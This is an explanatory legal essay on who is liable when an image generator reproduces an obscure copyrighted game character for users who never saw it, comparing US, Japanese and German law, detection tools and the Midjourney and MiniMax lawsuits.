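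The reply is a weak answer to the charge of copying. US courts have long held that a person who copies from a copy also copies the original. In *De Acosta v. Brown* (1944), the court held a magazine publisher liable for printing a story that its author had taken from someone else's screenplay, although the publisher did not know this. The partners are in much the same position, with the image service in place of the dishonest author. The copying element concerns where the likeness came from, and it came from the old screenshots, even though no person in their case knowingly copied the guardian.

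Cohen imagines a "clean room" in which the same user works with the same kind of model, but every item that derives from the protected work has been removed from the training data. For the guardian, the removed items would include screenshots, scans and fan art. Cohen regards users as blameless if they would be very unlikely to produce something substantially similar to the protected work in the clean room.

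The partners easily pass this test. They typed a few words about antlers and moss, and a model that had never processed a picture from the old games would almost never have added the lantern and the keys. But the same thought experiment also supports the owner's case. If the details would not have appeared without the old pictures, then those pictures caused them, and the partners cannot claim independent creation.

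In *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, Liang and Lu (2026) propose making this causal link the whole test of infringement. An output would infringe a work if the model could not have generated it without that work in its training data. They find that this restriction stops mattering as the collection of works grows if human creations are "light-tailed", meaning that extremely unusual works are very rare, because other works can then supply the same material. If unusual works are more common, the restriction can keep mattering. The test would help the owner of an odd, obscure character, because few other works could have supplied a detail such as a lantern on an antler. But it is not current law, and it would drop the requirement of substantial similarity in protected expression.

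Users who invented the details themselves have a better defence. If the partners had sketched a bark mask, a lantern and brass keys before they opened the image service, and had put all three in the prompt, they could argue that the details were their own idea and the resemblance was a coincidence. Dated sketches and saved prompts would support them. The prompt in the hypothetical case weakens this defence because it shows that the partners asked for none of the three details.

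### Japan's rule for users who did not know the work

Japan also requires both similarity and a link between the two works, which Japanese lawyers call reliance or dependence. In March 2024, a subcommittee that advises the Japanese government on copyright published its *General Understanding on AI and Copyright*, which directly addresses users who did not know the work. Ueno (2024), a law professor who was a member of the subcommittee, translates and explains the document in *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan*.

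The subcommittee considered that training on a work gives objective access to it, even if the user did not know of the work. If the output is similar to the work, reliance is generally presumed and the user may be infringing. A flow chart from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, which the university consortium AXIES reproduces in English, covers the possible situations.

| Did the user know the work? | Did the developer train on it? | Reliance |
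|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either way | Yes |
| No | Yes | Presumed |
| No | No | No |

The two partners would fall into the middle row. They could rebut the presumption by showing that technical measures prevent the model from outputting original expression from its training works. This exception seems of little use to a small game studio, because the partners do not have the developer's technical records and the picture of the guardian is itself good evidence that no such measures worked.

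Researchers have tried to define what a technical guarantee of this kind would look like. Vyas and colleagues propose a standard called near access-freeness. For a model that meets it, the following holds for every prompt x and every protected work c that the standard covers:

p(similar to c | x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe_c(similar to c | x)

The left side is the probability that the model returns something substantially similar to c. The right side is 2ᵏ times the same probability for a "safe" model trained without access to c. If k is 3, the real model is at most eight times as likely as the safe model to produce the guardian, so its probability of doing so would normally be tiny.

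Cohen proves that a model can meet this standard and still return a training work word for word or pixel for pixel. A prompt that contains only the work's unprotected ideas, which is roughly what the partners typed, can trigger this. His alternative standard requires that if a user's chance of copying in the clean room is at most β, the chance with the real model is at most κ. He shows that developers can meet it with differentially private training, which limits how much any one item can affect the model, but only if the training data contains no more than one item derived from each protected work. Hundreds of fan drawings of the same guardian would violate that condition, and Cohen concedes that developers are unlikely to find enough clean data for large general models.

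The Japanese presumption was controversial long before 2024. Ueno quotes a 2017 government committee report that set out both sides. If training never counted as reliance, people could copy by using AI, or copy by hand and pretend an AI did it. If access through training always counted, the defence of independent creation would fail, which would leave less room for free expression. Another proposal would distinguish between models that retain a work's expression and models that have only absorbed its ideas. The Japan Patent Attorneys Association describes further positions in JPAA (2025), including one that would make the user prove that the earlier work did not contribute to the output. A studio could hardly prove this if it had never seen the training data.

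Courts do not have to follow the subcommittee's views, which the Cultural Council (文化審議会), in *AI と著作権に関する考え方について* (2024), described as not legally binding and planned to review as cases accumulate. In July 2024, the Agency for Cultural Affairs (文化庁) gave developers, users and rightsholders practical advice in *AIと著作権に関するチェックリスト＆ガイダンス* (2024). The issue was still on the government's agenda in 2026. A paper from the Cabinet Secretariat (内閣官房) lists responsibility for AI outputs among the new problems for intellectual property law, and Sekiguchi (2026), in *Japan’s 2026 IP plan moves AI copyright, piracy battles into growth strategy*, reports plans for work on stronger civil remedies and collective enforcement. Collective enforcement could help small owners who cannot afford their own lawsuit.

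### A shared genre look and a shared design

To establish infringement, a rightsholder who proves copying must also prove substantial similarity in protected expression. The similarities that help to prove copying may not meet this requirement, because they can be minor or concern unprotected elements.

The federal courts in California compare works in two stages, which Lee describes in Woodland's case. The extrinsic test separates protected from unprotected elements and compares the protected ones objectively. A judge can end the case at this stage. If the claim survives, a jury or other fact-finder applies the intrinsic test and decides how similar the works would appear to a reasonable observer. Woodland failed the extrinsic test as well as the access requirement. Both men had posted semi-naked photographs of themselves in various poses, but copyright protected only how each picture selected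 and arranged its elements, and those arrangements differed too much.

A court applying the extrinsic test to the forest guardian would disregard the antlers and moss, along with the moody lighting and loose brushwork of game concept art. Copyright generally does not protect an artist's overall style, as the Congressional Research Service notes, so an owner can lose a case over a picture that feels very much like its game.

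| What the output shares with the old guardian | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Antlers, mossy cloak, misty forest, painted concept-art look | No infringement |
| All of these, plus a wooden mask of a different shape | Probably no infringement |
| The same cracked bark mask, lantern on the left antler and row of brass keys, in a new pose | Probably infringement |
| The same three details, redrawn as a cheerful cartoon | Possibly infringement, depending on how closely the details match |

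The studio's picture belongs in the third row. The partners can correctly argue that masks, lanterns and keys are each common objects. The owner will answer that copyright protects a creative combination even if nobody could own its parts. A court could reasonably go either way if the lantern and keys in the two designs looked quite different up close. According to the Congressional Research Service, some courts compare the "total concept and feel" of two works, while others have considered whether an ordinary person would fail to tell them apart. The first test favors an owner whose design the model has altered.

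The old games' obscurity makes little difference at this stage, because the owner's lawyer will show jurors the two guardians side by side. Jurors can then compare them easily, even if they have never heard of the games. The partners could not do this because they never had both pictures.

### What an unwitting user may have to pay

If the owner wins in the United States, it can ask for an injunction ordering the studio to stop selling the game with the guardian in it. The owner does not have to prove fault, but judges decide case by case whether to grant an injunction. Complying could cost a small studio more than any damages, because it would have to replace the figure, redo the animations and the store page, and perhaps withdraw the game in the meantime.

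The owner can also claim its actual losses and the studio's profits from the infringement, even if the studio infringed innocently, but the sums may be small. The owner has sold nothing from the series since 1998, so it has lost no sales and can at most claim the fee it might have charged for a licence. If the game costs $15, the 4,000 copies brought in $60,000, and the owner has to prove only that figure. The studio must then prove its costs and show how much of the profit came from other parts of the game. If it made $15,000 after costs and a court attributed a tenth of that to the guardian, the owner would receive $1,500, a small fraction of what a federal lawsuit costs.

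An owner can choose statutory damages without proving any loss, and they exist partly for cases where loss is hard to prove. A court can normally award between $750 and $30,000 for each work, regardless of how many copies the infringer sold. The maximum is $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The court may reduce the award to as little as $200 if the infringer proves that they did not know they were infringing and had no reason to believe so.

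The partners have a fair claim to this reduction for the four months before the letter arrived. If they ignore the letter and keep selling, a court could find that they infringed wilfully. All parts of a compilation or adaptation also count as one work, so an owner whose fifty icons come from a single game may well receive one award rather than fifty.

A copyright notice can rule out the reduction in damages for innocent infringement. The old games did not need a notice, but many publishers in the 1990s still printed one. Under section 401(d) of the Copyright Act, a court gives no weight to a claim of innocence if the published copies "to which a defendant … had access" carried a proper notice. The partners never held one of the old boxes, so the rule seems not to affect them.

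However, courts have read a parallel rule for music broadly. In *Maverick Recording v. Harper* (2010), a federal appeals court denied the reduction in damages for innocent infringement to a woman who had downloaded songs as a teenager. The files carried no copyright notices, but the CDs in shops did, and the court considered that sufficient. Justice Alito doubted this reading when the Supreme Court declined to take the case. An owner who has used the training data to prove access to the work might argue that it also gave the studio access to the notice on the title screen, although the partners never saw it.

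### Why many small owners cannot claim statutory damages

Copyright exists without registration, but the owner of a US work must register it before suing. Under section 412 of the Copyright Act, an owner can seek statutory damages and attorney's fees only if it registered the work before the infringement began. The one general exception is a grace period of three months after first publication.

| When the owner registered | What it can claim from the studio |
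|---|---|
| Before the infringement began, or within three months of first publication | Injunction, and either statutory damages or actual losses and profits; possibly lawyers' fees |
| Later, for example after seeing the fan's post | Injunction, actual losses and profits |
| Never | Nothing in court until it registers, if the work is American |

Many owners of little-known works fall in the second row. Large film companies routinely register their works, but a webcomic artist or hobbyist game maker may never have heard of the requirement, or may see no point in paying to register something that earns nothing. By the time they discover a copy, it is too late for registration to make statutory damages or attorney's fees available, even for later sales of the same game. In *Derek Andrew v. Poof Apparel* (2008), a federal appeals court treated a continuing series of similar infringements as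 one infringement that began with the first act.

A foreign owner, such as the Japanese developer of an old console game, can usually sue in the United States without registering the work, because the registration requirement applies only to US works. But section 412 still bars the owner from statutory damages if it did not register in time. Few owners in countries without a registration system would think to register a game in the United States if they never sold it there.

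The outcome of the invented case may therefore depend on whether the old publisher registered the work in the 1990s. If it did, the present owner can threaten the studio with an award of up to $30,000, or more if the studio keeps selling. If it didn't, the owner may have a sound claim worth $1,500 but no way to recover its legal costs. The owner could turn to the Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal within the US Copyright Office that can award up to $7,500 per work even after late registration, but the studio can opt out.

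### Fault in Japan and Germany

Japan and Germany do not require registration, but in both countries damages depend on fault. A slide from Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府) lists injunctions, damages and criminal penalties as possible consequences once an owner has shown similarity and reliance. An injunction requires no further proof, but for damages the owner must also prove intent or negligence under article 709 of the Civil Code. Criminal penalties generally require intent. Unlike Japanese patent law, the Copyright Act does not presume that an infringer was negligent. The two partners could therefore be infringers in Japan because of the model's training data and still owe no damages, if a court found that they had taken reasonable care.

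German law divides the remedies in a similar way. Under section 97 of the German Copyright Act, an owner can obtain an injunction without proving fault if there is a risk that the infringement will continue or recur. Damages require intent or negligence. German courts expect businesses to take considerable care and normally to make sure that they hold the rights to what they publish, so having found the material online is a poor excuse. It is less clear what care a court would expect from a studio whose picture had no visible source.

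An innocent infringer in either country may still have to pay something like a normal licence fee under the law of unjust enrichment, for using another person's property without paying. Under section 100 of the German Copyright Act, an infringer who was not at fault may also pay compensation instead of withdrawing the product, if withdrawal would cause disproportionate harm and the owner can reasonably be expected to accept money. The studio could then keep the guardian in its game for roughly the price of a licence.

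## Why users cannot check every output

The two partners could have looked for the source of their forest guardian before releasing the game. A reliable check would need a searchable record of protected characters and assets, a program that recognises a design in a new pose or style, and someone who can judge whether a match is close enough to infringe. Tools exist for each step, but they work best when the source is famous or the user already knows which work to look for.

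### Registers without pictures

The U.S. Copyright Office replaced its online catalogue with a new search system in June 2025, as Price (2025) reported in *U.S. Copyright Office Replaces Online Public Catalog with Copyright Public Records System*. According to the Office's *Copyright Online Resources*, the system covers works registered since 1978, so it should list the old games if their publisher registered them. But a search returns registration data, such as titles and owners, and users cannot search with a picture. The Office's "Copyright Imaging System" holds images of application forms and recorded documents, and is available only on site. For works registered from 1955 to 1977, the Office's *Virtual Card Catalog* offers scanned index cards without copies of the works.

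Anyone can pay the Copyright Office to search its records, including the copies that applicants deposited. Section 705(c) of the Copyright Act, reprinted by Counsel Stack, requires the Office to report what it finds about "any particular deposits, registrations, or recorded documents". A search helps a customer who already suspects a certain game, but the partners had only a picture.

Even a register with pictures would omit the many protected works that nobody registered. The number of possible matches is also enormous. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) uses 173,810 character descriptions from a single creative-writing site, CharacterHub.

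Trademark offices offer image search, but their databases are unlikely to include a supporting character from a 1990s game. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, lets anyone upload a picture to its Global Brand Database and look for similar marks. Such databases mostly hold names and logos that identify a seller's goods, and they include a character only if somebody registered it as a brand.

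Fan archives are probably more useful for this purpose. With Danbooru's tags, a user can search for antlers and a lantern together without knowing any names. A fan wiki may describe the guardian in words that an ordinary web search can find. But these archives cover only what fans have uploaded.

### Finding a source from a picture

Reverse image search is the obvious next step because it takes a picture as input and covers much of the web. It works well when the picture, or something very close to it, is already online. A generated picture of a guardian in a new pose has no exact copy online, although the search may still return similar-looking pictures.

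*When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) measured a related task, tracing videos to their original sources. The researchers sent 16 frames from each video to Google Lens and collected up to 160 web addresses per video. At least one address led to the source for only 26 percent of the videos. Lens did well when a frame matched a thumbnail or cover image on the web, but its index often lacked ordinary frames from the middle of a video. It may also lack screenshots from the middle of an old game.

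Searching by text worked better. Claude Opus 4.6 found 54 percent of the sources while returning at most six videos per search, and the best text method found 60 percent. These methods relied on people, places and events shown in the videos. The partners could describe the lantern and keys in a web search, but they had no name or event to add.

Commercial image-matching services such as Pixsy mainly serve owners, who upload their pictures to find copies online. Such a service might lead the rightsholder to the studio's store page, but it would not help the studio identify whose work it had copied. Research tools often have a similar limit. *CopyJudge* (2025) describes a system in which several vision models debate whether a generated image is too similar to a protected one, but someone must first supply the protected image.

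Even if someone assembled a large catalogue of characters, a program would still have to recognise each one in pictures that the catalogue does not contain. *Re:Cognize* (Baranwal, Kataria and colleagues, 2026) tested five programs on a similar problem, recognising manga characters from panel to panel as their poses and clothes change.

| Reference drawings available for each character | Best program put the right character first |
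|---|---|
| One | 37% |
| Five | 44% |
| A fifth of all drawings of the character | 57% |

These results come from eight manga series with about nine characters each, and the program only had to choose among characters from the same series. With one reference drawing per character, random guessing would have been right about 13 percent of the time. With five drawings each, the same program reached 65 percent on a different manga collection, so results vary considerably with the material. Both right and wrong matches received high similarity scores, so it is hard to choose a cut-off that removes the errors. A catalogue of a million characters would offer far more chances for a wrong match.

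### Asking a vision model

The easiest check is to show the picture to a chatbot and ask whether it depicts an existing character. This can work for well-known characters. *WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models name things in pictures, using 3,500 questions. About 15 percent concerned entertainment, including films and game characters such as Bayle the Dread, a dragon from *Elden Ring*.

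| Model | Score on entertainment questions |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.8 |

The scores are close to the percentage of correct names, because these models answered nearly every question. They understate how well the models recognise very famous subjects, since Zhou and colleagues dropped any question that all five models in a preliminary round got right. Moonshot AI, which made both the test and Kimi K2.5, published these results in January 2026. Several of the models now have newer versions, which probably score higher. But the models made more errors on rarer subjects, and this is likely to remain true for characters that seldom appear in any training data.

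In *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026), a system that uses Wikipedia to answer questions about pictures was much less accurate on little-known subjects. Its accuracy was 74.3 percent for subjects whose Wikipedia pages had more than 10,000 views a month and 41.2 percent for those with fewer than 100. The test covered general subjects rather than characters. In a manual review of 1,200 failures, the subject was missing from the reference collection in 26 percent of cases. The forest guardian would probably be missing too.

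A model may also give no useful warning that an answer is a guess. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro reported at least 95 percent confidence in more than 85 percent of its answers, although fewer than half of its answers in the main test were correct. If the partners had asked such a model whether their guardian was an original design, a confident yes would have been weak evidence.

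*Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined why models fail at such questions. The researchers gave four recent open models 1,257 questions about subjects shown only in a picture. In 76 percent of the wrong answers, the model had mistaken the subject for something else. When the researchers replaced the picture with the subject's name, the models answered 85 percent of those questions correctly. The models often had the necessary information but failed to connect it with the picture.

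The researchers then inserted hints into the models' reasoning. A general description of the picture raised the rate of correct identification by 2.1 points, while a distinctive detail, such as the keys that traditionally identify Saint Peter in paintings, raised it by 13.3 points. This suggests that the partners could do better by pointing to the mask, lantern and keys, which they had not requested, and asking whether any known character has all three. The method has limits, because Min and colleagues chose the details knowing the right answer and tested only subjects that the model sometimes identified without help. Training one small model to notice such details raised its WorldVQA accuracy only from 20.5 to 22.3 percent.

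A user can ask only whether a picture contains protected material, without asking for a name. Hoag and colleagues tested 14 vision models on 14,809 labelled pictures and used the best one as the judge in their study of image generators. Calculated from its published scores, the judge flagged about 86 percent of the pictures that showed the intended subject and about 48 percent of those that did not. Some of the pictures without the intended subject may have shown a different celebrity or logo, so the true false-alarm rate could be lower. When the judge correctly flagged a picture with one subject, it named that subject correctly about 90 percent of the time.

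Older models produced many false alarms even for famous characters. In *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025), researchers at Rutgers University tested seven models on Batman, Iron Man, Spider-Man, Superman and Super Mario. The pictures included lookalikes that human reviewers had judged not to show the character. Claude 3.5 caught every picture of the real characters, but 36 to 58 percent of its alarms were false, depending on the character. A studio that wants an ordinary superhero in a cape would get many false alarms.

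### Deciding whether a match matters

A match shows only that two pictures look alike. Someone must then answer the questions a court would ask about ownership and protected expression. This might take a minute for a mossy cloak, but a lawyer could spend several hours on the bark mask and brass keys and still be unsure.

Software can help with the easy cases. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that scores the similarity of texts using criteria from EU copyright law. It was more reliable for very high or very low similarity than for borderline cases. Scores for characters varied more than most. The paper attributes this partly to the law, since human experts also disagree about when a character is distinctive enough to protect. The researchers wrote the test pairs themselves to represent clear levels of similarity, so the results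 do not show that a court would agree with the scores.

### What screening costs

Suppose that a studio generates n images, a share p of them match protected works, and its detector catches a share s of those matches. The number of matches that it misses is

n · p · (1 − s)

If 1 percent of 500 images are matches and a detector catches 30 percent of those matches, it misses 500 × 0.01 × 0.7 = 3.5 on average and catches 1.5. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the match rate for ordinary prompts. A catch rate of 30 percent is plausible for obscure characters given the tests above, though none of them measured exactly this.

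The number of false alarms also grows with the size of the catalogue. If a detector compares n images with m works and wrongly reports a match in a share f of all comparisons, it will raise an expected n · m · f false alarms. With a million works and a false-match rate of one in a million, 500 images produce about 500 false alarms. Reviewing them at ten minutes each takes about 83 hours, and only one or two of the roughly 500 alerts concern a real match.

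The studio can reduce false alarms by setting a stricter cut-off, but it will then usually miss more real matches. A larger catalogue covers more little-known works but produces more false alarms. A false-match rate of one in a million is also very optimistic. With one reference drawing for each of about nine characters, the best program that Baranwal and colleagues tested usually chose the wrong one.

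A partial check can hurt the studio in court. If the studio ran a detector, received 500 alerts and reviewed only 50, the rightsholder might discover that one of the other 450 had flagged its guardian. It could then argue that the studio had reason to suspect the infringement and ignored it, which would weaken any claim to innocence. A studio that ran and documented a modest search would be in a better position on damages, but it would still be liable if the search missed the match.

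### How players found the copies in *Neverness to Everness*

The public often checks outputs after release. *Neverness to Everness*, an open-world role-playing game by Hotta Studio, launched on 29 April 2026. Within hours, players noticed that one of its animated advertisements looked very much like *Weathering with You*, Makoto Shinkai's popular 2019 film, according to Woods in *Neverness To Everness “Reworking” In-Game AI-Generated Assets After Community Backlash*. The advertisement promoted a fictional film called *Clear Skies in Summer*. GosuGamers reported that some players thought the resemblance might be a deliberate reference.

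Before the launch, the game's producer had said the studio would never use AI for core assets or character portraits. A well-known streamer who had agreed to a paid broadcast of the game now accused the companies of lying to her about AI, and one of its voice actors threatened to leave. After almost a week of complaints, the studio released a statement, which Siliconera's *NTE* reprints in full. The studio said it had used AI-assisted tools on "a small number of background and environmental assets" and was reworking *Clear Skies in Summer* and another video, *Pink Paws Heist*. The studio did not mention Shinkai's film or explain how the likeness arose.

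When the Anime News Network visited the reported location four days after launch, it found an apparent spoof of the superhero series *Kamen Rider* instead of the original advertisement, according to Iikura-Gross in *NTE*. The original may already have been gone by then. The outlet did not verify the earlier footage itself.

The players found the likeness quickly because so many of them knew the film. Hotta Studio's staff could well have recognised it too, so the episode is not a clear example of unwitting copying. Only a few people could notice a copy of a forgotten adventure game, so it could stay in a released product for months, as in the invented case, or for good. Meanwhile, the studio would keep selling the product and building on the design, which would make the design more expensive to replace.

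Studios can miss generated art in internal review even when they know they have to remove it. In March 2026, Pearl Abyss apologised for leaving AI-generated pictures in *Crimson Desert* that it had intended to replace before release (Video Games Chronicle, *Crimson Desert developer apologizes for ‘accidental’ inclusion of AI art*, 2026).

### Which users can reasonably be expected to check

There is still a good case for leaving the responsibility with users. Publishers dealt with uncertain sources long before generative AI by clearing rights, keeping records and buying errors and omissions insurance, which covers claims such as copyright infringement. Users also decide what to do with each output and can freely discard it. The partners, for example, chose to sell the picture the image service produced.

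Counting only the images a studio publishes strengthens this argument. Suppose the studio generates 500 images but publishes 20, and the other numbers stay the same.

| | All 500 images | The 20 that ship |
|---|---|---|
| Expected matches with protected works | 5 | 0.2 |
| Expected matches missed | 3.5 | 0.14 |
| Chance of missing at least one | 97% | 13% |
| Expected false alarms | 500 | 20 |
| Review time | 83 hours | 3 hours 20 minutes |

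A studio can spare three hours for review, but the calculation holds only if the 20 images are a random selection. The partners chose their guardian because they liked the mask, lantern and keys, which came from somebody else's character. If users tend to prefer pictures with unusual, specific details, the published images may contain a higher share of matches than the discarded ones.

Users can also alter a picture without finding its source. The partners could have treated every striking detail they had not requested as suspect and replaced it with one of their own. With a different mask and no lantern or keys, their guardian would have shared little with the old one except antlers and moss. An artist could do this in a few hours without a catalogue. It works less well when the protected expression lies in the picture's whole arrangement rather than in a few replaceable details.

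Human artists also copy without realising it. In 1976, a US court held that George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" infringed the copyright in the Chiffons' hit "He's So Fine", even though he had copied it subconsciously. Companies that hire artists have always accepted some risk of this, but a freelancer is unlikely ever to have seen the old games. A studio can also ask a freelancer which references they used, while an image service usually returns a picture without listing its sources.

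The case for user responsibility is therefore strongest for a large publisher, which may use a few dozen generated pictures in a game, employ artists who can redraw them, and have lawyers and insurance for the remaining risk. It also applies to anyone who names a protected character in the prompt or recognises one in the output. It applies only in part to a two-person studio. The partners can reasonably be expected to run an image search on their main characters and change details they did not ask for, but not to compare every texture and icon with a million older works.

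The argument applies least well when a game generates characters during play. The studio cannot inspect, alter or discard a picture before a player sees it, so any check must be automatic, either in the game or in the operator's filters.

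## When the company running the model is itself the infringer

The owner of the old adventure games has a claim against the studio, but its two partners have sold 4,000 copies and may be unable to pay much. The operator of the image service probably has more money. If the operator itself made the picture of the guardian, it is a direct infringer, and the owner does not have to show that anyone there knew of the old games. If the studio made the picture using the operator's equipment, the owner must prove secondary liability, which has been harder since *Cox v. Sony*.

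To decide who directly infringed, US courts look for volitional conduct, meaning the act that caused the copy. They developed this requirement for machines that copy whatever a customer selects. In autumn 2026, the main lawsuits that could show how it applies to image generators were still at an early stage.

### Photocopiers, video recorders and websites

In *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996), a federal appeals court held a copy shop liable for coursepacks, bound sets of readings for university classes. Professors chose the excerpts, and the shop's employees copied them and sold the sets to students. If a student had copied the same pages on the shop's coin-operated machine, the student would have been the direct infringer, even though the shop earned money from the machine.

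In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), a California court compared Netcom, an internet provider, to the owner of a public photocopier. A critic of the Church of Scientology had posted its texts to an online discussion group, and Netcom's computers copied them automatically, as they did every message. The court held that direct infringement requires "some element of volition or causation", which is missing when a company's system merely copies what somebody else posts.

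The case closest to a generator is *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008). Cablevision, a cable company, let customers use their remote controls to record programmes on computers in its own building. The trial judge thought this resembled the copy shop. The appeals court disagreed, because asking an employee to make a copy differs from giving a command to a system that obeys automatically. It held that the customer made the recording, even though Cablevision owned the equipment and chose which channels to carry.

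In *ABC v. Aereo* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a company streaming broadcast television itself performed the programmes, mainly because it resembled the cable companies that Congress had meant to cover. Justice Scalia dissented and set out the volition requirement in detail. He wrote that video-on-demand services respond automatically to their customers, as photocopiers do, but differ in one crucial respect: "They choose the content." A dissent doesn't bind other courts, but this distinction fits generative models better than anything in the majority opinion.

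The federal appeals court that covers California, where the studios have brought their cases, explained in *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017) that volitional conduct means directly causing the infringement and does not refer to a state of mind. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), the property website Zillow was not a direct infringer for listing photographs that arrived through automated feeds from estate agents and others, but it was liable for 3,921 photographs that its moderators had selected and tagged for a searchable gallery of home designs. The court asked whether the company had exercised control beyond the general running of its website, selected the material, or instigated the copying.

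### Who made the forest guardian?

An operator can rely on *Cartoon Network* to argue that the two partners made the picture. They wrote the prompt, started the process and picked one result. No employee looked at the prompt, and the software processed it like millions of others. If the partners had found the lantern suspicious, they could have deleted the picture.

The rightsholder can answer that the machines in the older cases returned what the customer had selected. A Cablevision customer who recorded a cartoon got that cartoon. The partners also pressed a button, but they did not select the guardian and could not have known it would appear. Robert Rosenberg, a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government, drew the same contrast between Midjourney and a video host: "YouTube didn't create the work. Midjourney created the work."

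How persuasive that answer is depends on what the user supplied.

| What the user gives the service | What comes from the user | What comes from the model | Better candidate for direct infringer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A picture of the guardian and a request for a new pose | The whole design | The pose | User |
| The guardian's name | The choice of character | All of its visible features | Disputed |
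| A description that includes the mask, lantern and keys | The idea of each feature | How each one looks | Disputed |
| The partners' prompt | Antlers, moss and a forest | The mask, lantern and keys | Operator |

In the second row, the operator can at least argue that the user ordered a particular character, as a video-on-demand customer orders a film. It can't argue this in the last row, because the partners supplied only elements that copyright does not protect, and everything that makes the picture a possible infringement came from the model. If volitional conduct means causing the protected part of the copy, the partners' act probably does not qualify. They had to press the button to get the picture, but the same prompt would have been harmless in a model that was not trained on the old screenshots.

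Because the work is obscure, the operator can also argue that nobody at the service selected the guardian either. A video-on-demand company signs a licence for each film in its catalogue, and Zillow's moderators looked at the photographs they tagged, whereas the developer's software collected billions of pictures without anyone noticing this series. A court could decide that neither side exercised volition over the lantern and keys. There would then be no direct infringer, at least until the studio copied the image into its game.

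That would be an odd result, and the developer's inattention is a poor reason for it. Someone who photocopies a whole library without reading the titles still copies every book. Netcom and Zillow received their material from other people, but a developer that scrapes the web fetches the material itself, which looks more like instigating the copying. The difficulty is that the scraping is far removed from the picture. The developer chose the data, perhaps years earlier, and the operator in the invented case chose only which finished model to run. A court that insists on a close causal link might find that the developer acted too early and the operator had too little influence on the design. The rightsholder has a simpler case against a company that both develops and runs the model.

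### The suits against Midjourney

Midjourney trains its own models and sells access to them. In June 2025, Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) called Midjourney's image service a "virtual vending machine" for copies of their works. The metaphor suits a claim of direct infringement because the company decides what a vending machine contains, even though the customer presses the button. The complaint alleges that Midjourney controls which copyrighted content it copies and includes in the service, and that a simple request for Darth Vader or the Minions returns a downloadable image of those characters.

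The studios' complaint also proposed that Midjourney reject prompts that ask for their characters and screen the finished pictures. Midjourney already blocked some violence and nudity, and other services had introduced copyright protections. A company's ability to filter weakens its comparison to the owner of a photocopier, who cannot normally inspect each page, but does not by itself make the company the one who copies.

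Warner Bros. Discovery sued Midjourney separately in September 2025. The introductory examples in its complaint, *WBE v. Midjourney* (2025), involve requests for Superman and Batman. Other examples are closer to the forest guardian. IPWatchdog's *Warner Bros. Complaint Alleges Midjourney’s Copyright Infringement is ‘Systematic’ and ‘Willful’* (2025) reports that prompts that named no characters, such as "classic comic book superhero battle", allegedly returned the company's characters. If so, Midjourney's customers did not choose Batman in the way that Cablevision's customers chose a programme.

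However, someone who asks for a classic comic book battle may well hope for Batman and will recognise him. Midjourney could argue that this user accepted an obvious invitation, but it could not argue the same about two partners who had never seen the guardian. The allegation therefore helps the owner of a little-known work on the question of who selected the character, although the example involves some of the most famous characters in the world.

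Warner Bros. also alleged that Midjourney had once stopped subscribers from turning many infringing images into videos, then lifted the restriction and described the change as an improvement (Cyprus Mail, *Warner Bros sues Midjourney over AI use of copyrighted characters*, 2025). That could help to show that Midjourney acted wilfully in the case of Batman, but not in the case of a character that no employee had ever thought about blocking.

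In its August 2025 answer to the Disney and Universal complaint, Midjourney (2025) denied that its platform is a vending machine. It called the platform an "instrument for user expression" that creates images only at the direction of its users, often after long experimentation. Midjourney also said it cannot know whether an image infringes without notice from the copyright owner and information about how the image is used, since fan art, experiments and criticism can all be lawful.

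The argument about experimentation depends heavily on the facts. A user who revises a prompt forty times, adding a bark mask in one round and a lantern in the next, has done much to shape the result, but the partners typed one generic sentence. The argument also fits awkwardly with Midjourney's description of its technology, in which the model synthesises a new image guided by the user's instruction and by statistical patterns from the training data. On this account, if the instruction does not mention an antler's ornament, the patterns determine it.

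Midjourney admitted that it has the right and ability to moderate prompts and had introduced no measures specific to the studios' works, though it denied that the law requires any. It also admitted that its searchable Explore gallery may display images its users have made. Displaying a picture in a company's own gallery is a separate act from generating it. If employees picked the guardian for such a gallery, the rightsholder could compare them with Zillow's moderators without settling who generated the picture.

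The court has combined the two suits. Its 2026 orders have concerned evidence rather than who makes the pictures, though some of that evidence bears on the question. In June, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*, a magistrate judge ordered the studios to produce some information about their own use of AI and rejected broader requests. Midjourney objected to the limits. Сизов (2026) reported in *Midjourney* that the company wanted every prompt the studios had entered into its service and every result, not only those that allegedly infringe. The complete set would show how often prompts failed before one returned a protected character. Frequent failures would support Midjourney's claim that the studios' examples required effort, while the vending machine metaphor would be more apt if failures were rare.

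On 29 September, the magistrate judge approved an agreement that requires Midjourney to provide all the images and videos used for versions 4 to 8 of its image model and for its video model, along with captions, metadata and any stored numerical representations, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). The studios' experts could use the captions to test whether generic words such as "superhero" usually accompanied pictures of Batman. That would help them show that Midjourney's choice of data, rather than the user's request, produced the character.

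The owner of a forgotten game would need this kind of evidence. But the material goes into cloud storage that the studios' outside lawyers and experts control, so the agreement does not help owners who are not part of the case. A small company would have to bring its own lawsuit and pay experts to search billions of items. PayAuthors reports that Midjourney's motion on contributory liability was still undecided. Either ruling would leave the direct claim open.

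### The MiniMax ruling

The MiniMax case has produced a ruling on similar claims. MiniMax's Hailuo AI service generates images and short videos. The complaint that Disney (2025), Universal and Warner Bros. filed in September 2025 names two companies behind it, Shanghai Xiyu Jizhi Technology in China and Nanonoble in Singapore. The studios allege that MiniMax infringes through its "own affirmative conduct", including selecting which works the service stores and makes available. This wording closely follows the kind of proof the appeals court looked for in *Zillow*.

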